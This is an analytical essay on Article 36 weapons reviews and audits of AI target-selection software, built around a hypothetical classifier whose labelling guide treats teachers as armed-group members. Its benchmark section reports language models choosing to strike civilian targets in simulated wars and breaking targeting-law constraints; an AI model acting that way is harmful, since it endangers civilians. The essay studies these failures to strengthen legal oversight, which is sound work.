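Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether AP I or any other international law that binds it would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field a weapon whose use would always be illegal, but the reviewer can approve one with restrictions if its use would be illegal only in some circumstances. Use of the payroll program would probably be illegal only in some circumstances, because the ministry could use the same list for other purposes, such as working out how the group is organised.

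More than 170 states have joined AP I, but few seem to conduct the reviews that Article 36 requires. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct them. Others may do so in secret. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) adds that there are no standard methods, so two states reviewing the same program could ask quite different questions.

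Lawyers disagree about whether customary law extends the duty to states outside the treaty. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006) argues that it does, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which ones are illegal. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) also describes the rule as arguably customary. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* notes that lawyers do not generally regard it as custom. Custom is hard to prove because so many states have joined the treaty that few are left whose conduct could show that states would follow the rule without it.

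Buchan knows of only two non-parties that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say that the law requires them.

Buchan finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions. They oblige every state to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, and Buchan argues that a state cannot do this without checking new weapons before it fields them. This duty covers only IHL and arises only shortly before use. It would still cover the payroll program, since the mismatch concerns IHL, but by the time it arose the supplier would have labelled the data and trained the model, and correcting the label would cost far more than at the start.

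A favourable review also has little legal effect between states. *Legal Reviews of Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a post on the ICRC blog by the legal scholar Dustin Lewis, cites the report of the committee that drafted Article 36. According to the committee's rapporteur, a state's own determination is not internationally binding. A ministry that approves the payroll label is therefore not protected if a court later reads the law differently.

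### Whether target-selection software counts

The ministry's lawyers might conclude that the program needs no review because it only produces a list. Whether they are right depends on the meaning of "weapon", "means" and "method", which the treaty does not define. A weapon is usually understood to be an instrument for carrying out attacks. A method is a way of using a weapon, such as bombing from high altitude. "Means" is harder to define. Lawyers once treated it as another word for weapons, but many now follow a definition that Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, proposed in 2003. It covers equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force".

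Buchan applies this definition to Israel's systems and concludes that Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? are means of warfare because they help people identify enemy forces and structures. They qualify even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate falls outside the definition. Buchan supports this view by citing 2023 work by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders on reviews of autonomous weapons.

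Klonowska (2022) reaches a similar result by a different route, arguing that states should review "technologies of warfare" and not only weapons. Klonowska proposes four criteria:

- whether the item could lead the state to break international law
- whether it is integral to military decisions such as targeting
- whether it supplies actionable information, by interpreting or filtering data instead of merely displaying them
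- whether the state intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities

The payroll program easily meets the last three criteria. The first is hard to apply because the ministry may not see any legal risk until someone has done the review. A lawyer who believes the supplier's description of the label would think the program finds members of an armed group, which sounds lawful. It would be safer to treat the last three criteria as sufficient.

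Under the third criterion, whether software needs a review can also depend on how a force describes it. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about operatives of armed groups. A database that only displays records would resemble Klonowska's example of a camera feed, which needs no review, whereas one that rates people clearly interprets the data. A reviewer would have to examine what the software does before accepting either description.

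States have not settled what needs a review under Article 36. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland said that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, was "up for debate". According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that decision-support systems need a review if they are part of a weapon platform or influence how forces use weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear how far the duty reaches, especially for components such as critical software, and say that neither states nor experts have addressed the question systematically. An annotation guide is further removed from the weapon than any of these components, so a reviewer who examines only the finished product may not ask for it.

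The United States reviews only "weapons or weapon systems", and a 1979 army regulation limited "weapon systems" to components that directly injure people or damage property, which a program that ranks names does not do. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, quotes the American government as saying that it also reviews every operation. That review might not expose a bad label, because the lawyer who checks a proposed strike may receive a file that already describes the person as a member, and would have to doubt a description that everyone else involved is using.

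The American gap may be narrower than Buchan's account suggests. The Lieber Institute points to a Pentagon acquisitions directive that covers information systems as well as weapons and requires the resulting systems to comply with the law of war. A determined lawyer could use it to examine target-selection software, though it doesn't require the lawyer to review the labels.

### What the reviewer receives

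If the ministry holds a review, it may well start from Lawand's guide, the ICRC's main advice on such reviews. The guide recommends that reviewers obtain a full technical description of the weapon, including the types of target its designers intended (for example, "personnel or materiel"), and data on the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism. The supplier of the payroll program could truthfully answer that the targets are members of an armed group and that the program finds 95% of the people whom the annotators called members. The reviewer would not learn from either answer that "members" includes teachers.

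Much of the remaining advice concerns physical weapons, covering the size of wounds, the death rate in hospital and the time the environment needs to recover. An annex reproduces parts of AP I, including the ban on attacking civilians, but omits the presumption of civilian status in Article 50 and Article 51(3), which sets out when civilians lose their protection from attack. These omissions were sensible in 2006, when a reviewer could assume that a soldier would decide whom to shoot. The Strategist reported in 2019 that an update was on the way.

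American reviewers ask three main questions, according to the Lieber Institute: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The second is the most relevant here, but a weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, and the payroll program can direct attacks very precisely at the wrong people. Wolf suggests that a method with an extremely high error rate may be indiscriminate, but that would help only if somebody counted the teachers as errors, and the test report lists them as successes. American lawyers also consider restrictions on use and how the weapon is meant to be used, which allows a closer examination.

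Lewis wrote specifically about AI and lists 16 things that a reviewer might assess, without claiming that the law requires any of them. Four could lead to the label:

- *Proxies*: whether parts of the software may stand in for legally relevant characteristics.
- *Representations*: how the models and their features are configured.
- *Biases*: which biases could arise in the software.
- *Normative inversion*: whether the software in effect assumes that anyone may be attacked, and so reverses the presumption of civilian status.

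The item on proxies is the most useful. A reviewer who pursued it would ask why receiving pay should indicate fighting, and the answer would reveal the mismatch. But Lewis describes the proxies as computational components, which a reviewer might take to mean only the features the program uses. Those features could be reasonable even if the labels in the training data are wrong.

Lawand, the three American questions and Lewis's list all leave out label definitions, annotation guides and annotator agreement figures. The passages Buchan quotes from Australia's 2024 guide concern when to hold a review and what conditions to attach. They allow a reviewer to find a system "generally lawful" subject to listed considerations about its use.

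In Buchan's example of how such conditions should work, tests show that an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in suitable conditions. This works because the errors vary with factors the testers changed. If the testers had used a reference label that counted armed police as combatants, the vehicle would make the same mistake in every kind of weather, and the test results would not reveal the error.

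Better explanations of the software would not necessarily help either. Buchan worries that modern AI is a "black box" whose good test results may come more from luck than from judgement, and wants technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. The payroll program could meet all three requirements. There could be an accurate explanation that it flagged a woman because her bank records resemble those of known members, but the reviewer would still have to ask how the supplier decided who the known members were.

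The strongest point in favour of the existing guides is the power they recommend for reviewers. Lawand says a reviewing authority should be able to demand any information and order any tests it needs. American army rules have long obliged developers to supply extra information and run experiments, such as studies of wounds, when the reviewing lawyer asks. A reviewer could use the same power to obtain an annotation guide and have independent lawyers label a sample, but would need to know that these things exist and that they matter.

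### Which reading of the law the reviewer applies

A reviewer who obtains the guide still needs a standard to compare it with. Article 36 refers to the rules that apply to the reviewing state, and in practice the reviewer uses that state's interpretation of them. For example, Norway's directive on reviews, which Lawand quotes, explicitly instructs reviewers to place particular emphasis on the views of international law that Norway has put forward internationally.

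An Article 36 review can detect a label that departs from the state's reading of the law, but it will pass a label that faithfully follows a contested reading. Lewis uses direct participation in hostilities (DPH) as an example of the disagreements that prevent states from reviewing weapons against one common set of rules. Under the American reading, a program that labels an armed group's full-time cook as a member would probably be correct. A reviewer in a state that follows the ICRC would have to reject the same label, so even if neither state's reviewer made a mistake, the cook's protection would depend on which army had bought the program.

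This matters most when states buy software from one another. Lawand stresses that a buyer must conduct its own review and may not rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's evaluation. McClelland warns that sellers may make "impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". An honest assertion about a classifier can be just as misleading. An American supplier may truthfully report that American lawyers approved the label, but the buyer will not learn how the label treats the cook unless its reviewer asks which reading those lawyers applied.

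A review may also miss a change in how a state interprets the law. Buchan argues that a state must review a weapon again if the state's international obligations change, and Lawand counts weapons whose legality a newly joined treaty may affect among those to be reviewed. But a ministry that narrows its interpretation of DPH has joined no new treaty, and its obligations are the same as before. Neither rule clearly requires it to check its existing systems, even though some of their labels will now be wrong. A ministry could fix this by listing the systems that rely on each interpretation and reviewing them whenever that interpretation changes.

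British and Norwegian reviewers also consider likely developments in the law, mainly to avoid buying weapons that may soon become illegal. The same caution would justify checking a label against rival interpretations. A state can identify the people its label exposes to attack but the ICRC's interpretation would protect, without adopting that interpretation. If they are a few hundred cooks and clerks, a minister can decide whether attacking them is worth the legal risk.

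### A label that changes after approval

Suppose the supplier corrects its guide, the ministry approves the program, and a war begins. Three months later, intelligence officers want more targets, so they add the group's police officers to the definition of "member" and retrain the program without changing its name, interface or code.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods. Buchan would treat an existing system as new after a material change, and rejects a duty to review AI systems continuously. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it lighter to save fuel.

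The wider label resembles the first case more than the second, because it exposes a new group of people to attack. But this argument may not succeed, because an officer could say that the program only found members before the change and still does only that. American army policy requires a new review when soldiers substantially change a system's intended use or anticipated effects. The officer could say that the intended use is the same, but the effects have changed, since the list now includes police officers who were not on it before.

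Australia's 2024 guide provides for reviews of an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders also favour this approach. Reviewers would then examine the program during the war without first having to prove that a change was material. This protects better against a label that widens in several small steps, none of which looks important by itself. An older instruction from the Australian Department of Defence required a review only before "new or materially modified" weapons, means and methods entered service, which was closer to Buchan's position.

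However, the passage Buchan quotes from the Australian guide concerns autonomous weapons, so it would not automatically cover a program that only advises an analyst, such as the ministry's. Continuous review also takes time from lawyers who may already have too little, and a reviewer who receives a routine report every month may stop reading it closely.

Lowering the threshold is a harder case for a review than changing the label. Suppose the ministry approved the program at a setting that flags 2,000 people, 10% of whom are not fighters. A lower setting flags 10,000 people, 40% of whom are not fighters. The number of people wrongly flagged rises from 200 to 4,000, though nobody has edited the guide or the code. Officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they were short of targets, and no army could hold a full legal review every day.

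| Change during the war | Is it material on Buchan's test? | Would review across the system's life find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The guide adds police officers to "members" | Probably, because new people become targets | Yes, if the reviewer compares versions of the guide |
| Officers lower the threshold | Arguable: the label is the same, but errors multiply | Only if the system records every setting |
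| Developers retrain on new cases with the same guide | Probably not, unless performance changes | Only if lawyers check a sample of the new labels |
| Officers use a surveillance tool to choose targets | Yes, because its function has changed | Yes, if somebody reports the new use |

Project Maven is a real example of the case in the last row. Assaad and Dorsey describe how it began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. They call this "intention creep" and think it should trigger a new review. A label can be adequate for video analysis but not for targeting. After a false match, an analyst searching hours of film for a vehicle loses a minute, but a targeting officer may attack the wrong object.

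A practical answer is to define, at approval, which changes count as material. The reviewer can approve one version of the guide, one range of thresholds and one purpose, and state that any departure suspends the approval until a lawyer has reviewed the change. Lewis similarly suggests that reviewers consider thresholds for additional review or for switching the system off. Lawand would also require a new review when evidence emerges about how a weapon performs in use. For the ministry, this might be a report that the program keeps flagging teachers.

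### Whether Lavender would have passed

In an article for Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and the Gospel could "in principle, satisfy the formal criteria" of an Article 36 review. They associate the systems with heavy civilian harm in Gaza, but place the fault less in the design or the initial assessment than in how the army used the systems to produce large numbers of targets very quickly.

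This argument has some legal support. Lawand, following the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, says a state need only consider a weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to foresee every misuse. A reviewer who received the Israeli military's procedure, which requires people to check every target, would see Lavender as one source among several. If officers later spent 20 seconds on each name, the reviewer could say they had ignored the conditions of the approval.

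But part of the reported fault existed before anyone used the system. According to +972 Magazine's source, the team that trained Lavender included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry among its examples of operatives. If that is true, the developers had already decided whom the program would look for. A reviewer could have discovered this by asking for the definition of "operative" and a list of the occupations in the training data. That definition is part of the system's design, and a reviewer can examine it just as they would a weapon's physical parts.

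This reply depends on a single anonymous source, and it doesn't completely refute Assaad and Dorsey. Lavender might indeed have satisfied the formal criteria, because the published criteria don't cover the class. In that case the criteria need changing, and passing the review would be little evidence that the system was lawful.

Design and use are also harder to separate than their argument requires. Lawand says that nobody can assess a means of warfare without considering how a force expects to use it. In October 2023, the army reportedly decided to bomb junior members at home as well as senior commanders, which changed the expected use of any system that listed them. That looks like a material change even on Buchan's stricter test, and a second review would have had to consider how officers could check thousands of names.

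Buchan's treatment of Where's Daddy? shows how far a review can address the way a system is used. The system alerts officers when a marked person is at home, so using it as intended puts families at risk. Buchan would have the reviewer warn commanders about excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate before each attack, and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller weapon. These conditions are good, but they assume that the person coming home is a lawful target, so a commander could follow all of them and still attack a civil defence worker.

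Israel is not a party to AP I and does not appear to have published a review of Lavender, so outsiders cannot know which of these questions its lawyers asked. The system would most likely have passed a review confined to the usual technical data, but a review that included the training labels could have caught the reported mismatch. Neither review would have stopped officers from taking shortcuts later.

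### Secrecy, expertise and the proposals of 2025 and 2026

States usually keep their reviews confidential for national security reasons. Buchan notes that this makes reviews uneven and leads outsiders to doubt that some take place. Lawand reported in 2006, however, that most American review reports were unclassified and open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and that Australia, Belgium and Sweden also had laws on public access. A state has no duty to publish its findings, but Lawand argues that it must tell other parties to AP I about its procedures if they ask. An ally could therefore ask whether reviewers examine labels, without asking to see the labels themselves.

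The reviewer also needs to understand the documents. Buchan expects legal reviewers to have a "good grasp" of the technology, including how developers trained the system and what the test results show, and thinks they will often need help from engineers or from the company that built it. But the company engineers who wrote the payroll program's guide may see nothing odd in it, and they have an interest in getting the program approved. Finding this mistake mostly takes a lawyer who knows that a classifier learns from labels and insists on checking how people assigned them.

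Military lawyers have also begun to complain about the speed of reviews. The Lieber Institute's article draws on a May 2025 symposium where participants discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them. Forces might then have to retrain their weapons within hours. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, the army lawyers who wrote the article, propose letting lawyers in fighting units write preliminary reviews, giving theatre commands power over some categories of modification, and setting up a central board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to screen and rank them. They also want the army to specify when retraining requires a new review.

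A lawyer close to the front may know that the local police carry rifles or that farmers guard their harvest at night, and so may notice a bad label sooner than someone in Washington. But that lawyer is less likely to have access to the training data, and works beside the officers who want more targets. Buchan doubts that a battlefield commander, even with a legal adviser, would have the technical knowledge to review AI. A state could reasonably let a unit's lawyer approve new pictures of tanks covered in tyres, since these do not change what counts as a tank, but reserve for a central authority any change to which people a label covers.

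Assaad and Dorsey want legal requirements built in from the planning stage, and want states to make companies demonstrate compliance before a purchase. This could be very effective for a classifier, because a ministry can put the definition of the class in the contract and refuse to pay for a model whose labeling guide defines it differently. The ministry would have far less influence after delivery. Australia's new policy on military AI commits it to Article 36 reviews of AI in weapon systems, according to The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026), which compares the policy to a statement of intent.

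The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons offer limited help with labels. In *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (October 2026), the ICRC called on states to establish rules, but their review conference that November failed to produce a clear mandate to negotiate binding ones. The talks also do not specifically cover decision-support systems, for which Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: add them to the existing talks, start a separate process, or take no special approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three, so the choice will depend on political will.

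A treaty that covered both kinds of system might still not address the payroll label. Proposals in these talks have often centred on meaningful human control, but an operator can have complete control over a list and still accept its mistaken definition of who is a member. A rule requiring states to record and review the definition of every target class would address the problem more directly. States could adopt it in their national procedures without waiting for a treaty.

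Openness could also help. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty provision, suggested making some results or processes public, involving independent bodies and automatically repeating the review when new evidence of harm appears. A force will rarely publish its target profiles, but it could publish the legal definition of a class without revealing the signs it uses to find members. If the class included teachers, human rights lawyers could then object before anyone attacked one.

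### Documents and questions for the reviewer

A reviewer can request the documents below without any special knowledge of machine learning. They apply to autonomous weapons and to decision-support systems alike.

| Document | Question | Mismatch it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal opinion defining the target class | Which reading of the law does it follow, and whom would a rival reading protect? | A contested reading that nobody chose openly |
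| Annotation guide, with all earlier versions | Does each instruction match the opinion? | "Member" means anyone on the payroll |
| Sources of the training labels | Who decided that these people were members, and on what evidence? | Names copied from old suspect lists |
| A sample of labelled cases, including rejected and doubtful ones | Would lawyers who have not seen the labels reach the same result? | Unwritten rules, or doubts that annotators hid |
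| Full table of agreement between annotators | Which people did they disagree about? | A high average that conceals disputes over one group |
| List of features and the legal fact each represents | Which civilians show the same signs? | Relatives, doctors or displaced families among the flags |
| Test report | What did the testers count as correct, and how common was the class? | Accuracy measured against the wrong label |
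| Threshold settings and the names of those who may change them | At what setting did the testers measure the errors? | An approval that covers a setting nobody uses |
| Operating procedure | What new information does the operator obtain, and in how much time? | A human check that repeats the program's own evidence |
| Log of changes since the last review | Has anyone altered the label, data, threshold or purpose? | A class that has grown during the war |

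The second row would be enough for the ministry. Most cases will be less obvious, because a guide may use the same words as the legal opinion while annotators give them a wider meaning. The reviewer should read some of the labelled cases before the supplier's summary, starting with people whose work brings them close to an armed group without making them fighters, such as police officers, rescue workers, clerks and medical staff. If the supplier refuses to provide the guide or the sample, the reviewer cannot tell whom the program is meant to find and should not approve it for choosing targets.

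An approval should name the class, the interpretation of the law, the version of the guide, the range of thresholds and the permitted use. It should also say which changes suspend it and who must report them. Experts at a 2023 meeting on autonomous weapons, whose report Buchan quotes, wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions under which a system was reviewed. With that information, an officer who wants to add the police to the list, and the officer's lawyer, would know that the approval does not cover the police.

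## What audits of data, models and strikes can detect

Suppose the ministry that bought the payroll program never noticed the mistake in its guide. After a year of use, the program still treats the armed group's teachers and clerks as members. An auditor has to find out whom the program has been selecting. The auditor can test it on new cases, examine the guide, have other lawyers repeat the labelling, or investigate strikes. Some of these checks would reveal the error within days, but others would miss it however many cases the auditor examined.

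### Testing on cases the program has not seen

A held-out test, which uses cases the developers kept out of training, is a good way to catch a program that has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. It cannot catch a wrong definition in the labelling guide, because annotators used the same guide to label both the training and test cases.

A perfect result also proves less than it seems to. If a program has a true error rate of p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

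(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the program makes no errors in 300 cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The cases must be independent, so 300 records about ten people don't count as 300 cases. The people in them must also resemble those on whom the force will use the program.

Above all, the reference labels must be right. If 50 of the 300 people are teachers and clerks whom annotators labelled "member", and the program flags all 50, the auditor will record 50 correct answers. The rule of three then puts the error rate below 1%, although the ministry's lawyers would say the program got 17% of cases wrong.

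Even with perfect labels, showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% may not be enough. In the earlier example of one million people, a 1% rate produced 9,900 wrong flags. A rate of 0.01% would still produce 99. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the auditor would need to test 30,000 people outside the class without an error.

### Auditing the annotation guide

When a program's answer differs from the reference label, the test score doesn't show which of them is wrong. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Yuehong Cassandra Tai and Qunhua Li of Pennsylvania State University propose an audit that looks for the cause before anyone uses a language model to label texts on a large scale. It has five steps:

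1. *Screen the categories.* The auditor runs the model on a development set with the original guide, and looks for categories with a very low score or a large gap between precision and recall.
2. *Locate the errors.* A table of the model's answers against the reference labels shows which categories it confuses.
3. *Find the cause.* The auditor reads five to ten documents for each type of error, together with the guide, the reference label and the model's answer.
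4. *Revise the guide.* The auditor changes one entry at a time, and only where the guide itself is at fault.
5. *Test the revisions.* The auditor compares the old and new guides on held-out documents that played no part in the earlier steps.

At the third step, the auditor assigns each type of error to one of four sources:

| Source of error | What the auditor finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The guide clearly supports the reference label | Improve or replace the model |
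| The reference labels | The guide supports the model's answer, or similar documents have different labels | Check the labels |
| The guide | The wording is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory | Clarify the wording |
| An open question of substance | The guide contains no criterion that would settle the case | Ask experts what the category should cover |

Open substantive questions about a targeting label are usually legal questions. An engineer who settles one by adding a sentence to the labeling guide has decided who may be attacked.

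Tai and Li tried the audit on the guide for political violence in Pakistan, which has 12 categories. They used 573 development documents, 1,045 held-out documents and the language model Llama 3.3. The model's recall for government attacks on civilians was only 0.46, and it classed 24% of those cases as attacks on non-state combatants. When Tai and Li read the documents, they found the near-identical reports of destroyed hideouts and houses that annotators had given opposite labels, so they blamed the reference labels and left the entry unchanged. Someone who saw only the figures might have concluded that the model classed victims as militants too often, and rewritten the entry.

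They did revise two other entries. The guide had defined "other" mostly as whatever fit no other category, and its entry for assassination could cover any body found with marks of violence. The new assassination entry requires some sign that the killer singled out the victim. On the held-out documents, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, while the average across all 12 categories barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734.

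Recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26, or from about 26 of the 78 reports to about 20, although nobody had edited that category's entry. Some of the category's reference labels are unreliable, so it is unclear how many of the additional misses were real mistakes. A force that revised a targeting guide could likewise lower recall for a protected category while its average score improved. Before any changes, an auditor should specify which categories must not get worse.

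Tai and Li warn that a higher score shows only that the model reproduces the reference labels better with the new wording. It "does not establish that the revision is substantively correct" or that the revision improves construct validity. Another of their comparisons supports this warning. A smaller model that Halterman and Keith had trained on human-labelled examples reached a recall of 0.70 for government attacks on civilians on the same 573 documents, but it may have done so partly by learning the annotators' unwritten habits.

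The audit needs few documents. When Tai and Li cut the development set to 20 documents per category, "other" still had the lowest score in 96% of 200 random draws. However, an auditor has to repeat the audit whenever the model changes. In their second test, revising the guide to statements about European summits based on one model's errors raised that model's score for the targeted category by 0.044 but lowered another model's by 0.029.

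The payroll program would probably pass all five steps. Its guide clearly defines a member as anyone the group pays, and the annotators and the program both apply that definition, so there are no disagreements to investigate. This kind of audit finds guides that are unclear or that annotators did not follow. Somebody has to compare a clear guide with the legal opinion, as a good legal review would, to find that it defines the wrong class.

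### Having other lawyers label the cases again

An auditor can also ask lawyers who haven't seen the original labels to relabel a random sample of cases, preferably in two groups. One group would receive only the ministry's legal opinion and the other only the guide. If the groups disagree about teachers, the guide departs from the opinion. If the lawyers with the guide agree with each other but not with the original annotators, the annotators probably followed rules that aren't in the guide.

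A small sample can reveal a large fault. If 5% of the people labelled "member" are teachers, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one teacher. Measuring the size of a fault takes more cases. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 300 will estimate that share to within about five or six percentage points. If each file takes 20 minutes, two groups of two lawyers would need a combined 400 hours for all four to read all 300. That is expensive for a legal office but costs very little compared with a targeting system.

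The auditor has to sample flagged and unflagged people separately. In the population of one million, a simple random sample of 300 would contain about three people who fit the label, which is too few to judge how the program treats them.

Relabelling is the most direct test of whether a label matches the law, but the lawyers can only use what is in the file. If a file shows that the group pays a woman but not what she does, they should answer "undetermined". They won't know that an entry describing a barracks is eight years old unless the file shows its date. If they all work for the same ministry, they will probably share its reading of the law. A ministry that wants to know how an ally or a court might see its label should therefore include some outside lawyers.

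### Borderline cases, groups and places

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children. Just Security cites this strike alongside an Israeli one in November 2023 that killed a grandmother and three granddaughters who had also been handling water jugs. An auditor can include such situations in a set of borderline cases. In one pair, a man loads water into a car, then the same man loads explosives in similar containers. If the program gives both the same score, no threshold can separate them. In another pair, only the man's home district changes, and the score should stay the same.

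Lawyers can write fifty such cases as text in a few days, which is enough to test a program that reads reports. Staging films or inventing realistic telephone records takes much longer. The auditor should keep the cases secret, because developers who know them may adjust the program to pass. For disputed people, such as the armed group's cook, the set should give the answer under each reading of the law, so that the auditor can tell which reading the program follows. The auditor can't use the set to estimate how often the program errs in use, because the cases were chosen for their difficulty.

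Tests by group and place measure error rates separately for the civilians most likely to share a sign with fighters, such as displaced families or nurses, and for each district or season, because an average can hide large differences. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Maven targeting software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30%.

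These tests need a lot of data. By the rule of three, an auditor must check 300 civilians and find no errors to show that the false-positive rate for one group in one place is below 1%. Testing five groups in each of four districts would require 6,000 people whose civilian status somebody has checked. The force would also have to record who is displaced or belongs to a minority, and it could misuse those records. The tests also rely on the reference labels, so relabelling should be done before testing.

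### Benchmarks of language models on the law of targeting

Armed forces have started to use language models to propose plans and targets. Researchers have responded with benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing models. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model plays six anonymous countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chooses up to three actions from a list of 30, including sending messages and 15 kinds of strike. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, 10 each for the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

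All three models chose to strike civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, based on the average of three past attacks. The mean expected deaths for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A benchmark made up of separate questions could have missed this increase.

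Drinkall decided which targets were military, dual-use or civilian, but does not claim to compare the models with objectively correct answers. Most of the choices are uncontroversial, though a commercial airport, which the list treats as civilian, could become a military objective if an air force used it. The list also identifies each target for the model, which is a bigger limitation for anyone auditing a label, so the benchmark tests whether a model will choose to bomb a hospital but not whether it can recognise one. None of the strikes requires the model to decide whether a person belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities.

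*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, comes closer to testing legal judgement. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with country names removed. The scenarios contain legal problems such as human shields and military objectives beside protected buildings. The lowest-scoring model, a small version of Llama, respected 31% of the legal constraints, and the highest-scoring, Claude Opus 4.6, respected 92%. Models that noticed more constraints also broke fewer, which suggests that most violations came from overlooking a rule.

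Three experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models applied the checklists to the answers and decided by majority vote. All three judges were also among the nine models tested, and two of them received the two highest compliance scores. They are strong models, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but an auditor should repeat the scoring with judges that are not in the test. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the recorded violations, and academic experts and officers did not come close to agreeing on that question in the study by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, so a checklist written by three other experts might have produced quite different scores.

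Li and colleagues also found that the small Llama model's compliance fell from 31% to 7.5% when they compressed it to use less memory. A force that tests a full-size model and then shrinks it to fit a vehicle's computer therefore has to test it again. In the same study, the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, even without the names, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would behave in that conflict.

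Developers have since released successors to the leading models in both studies, so the scores are dated. Benchmarks like these can help a ministry rule out a bad model before buying it, but they can't be used to audit the ministry's own label because they don't contain its guide, data or reading of the law. A benchmark for that purpose would need to describe people such as the bomb assembler and the part-time fighter and give an answer for each reading of the law.

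### Checking after a strike

Investigators who reach the site of a strike can learn who was in the building and what they did for a living, which earlier tests cannot show. But their conclusions depend on how they classify the dead. If a force attacked a man because a program labelled him a member of an armed group, and nobody proves otherwise, he may be recorded as a member. Records of American drone strikes likewise described unidentified people as militants.

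In an invented case, a force has killed 200 people whom a program had flagged. Investigators establish that 50 were lawful targets and 12 were civilians, but can't determine the status of the other 138. If the force counts everyone as a lawful target unless someone proves otherwise, it will report that 94% of the flags were correct. The evidence shows only that the share is between 25% and 94%. If developers then add the 188 people counted as lawful targets to the training data, the next version of the program will be trained on 138 labels that came from the previous version and were never verified.

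Investigations of strikes also leave out everyone the force did not attack. They cannot show how many members the program missed, or how many civilians it flagged who survived because an operator rejected the flag or no strike took place. An auditor can fill part of this gap by checking random samples of people who were flagged but not attacked and people who were never flagged. The first sample is particularly useful because it can expose a bad label before anyone dies. These checks require more information about civilians, and heavier surveillance is one of the harms that Just Security attributes to military AI, so the auditor should start with information the force already holds.

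The pace of modern campaigns makes it impractical to investigate every strike thoroughly. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets in the American and Israeli campaign in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. If a basic inquiry took one investigator two days, examining all of them would take 34,000 working days. Examining a random sample of 300 would take 600 working days and give a fairly precise estimate of how often strikes hit the wrong target, provided that investigators could settle most cases.

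Just Security reports that the United States has sharply reduced its resources for assessing civilian harm since early 2025, although the policies remain formally in force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the administration has also tried to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but it needs Congress to repeal the law requiring the center.

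Some failures can be found only by investigating a strike, as the one on the school in Minab illustrates. An audit of the database could have found the old entry that listed the school as a military site. But press reports by July indicated that commanders had also bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, which no test of data or software would have revealed. To find that kind of failure, investigators need logs of who saw which warning, and when.

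### Access, secrecy and contractors

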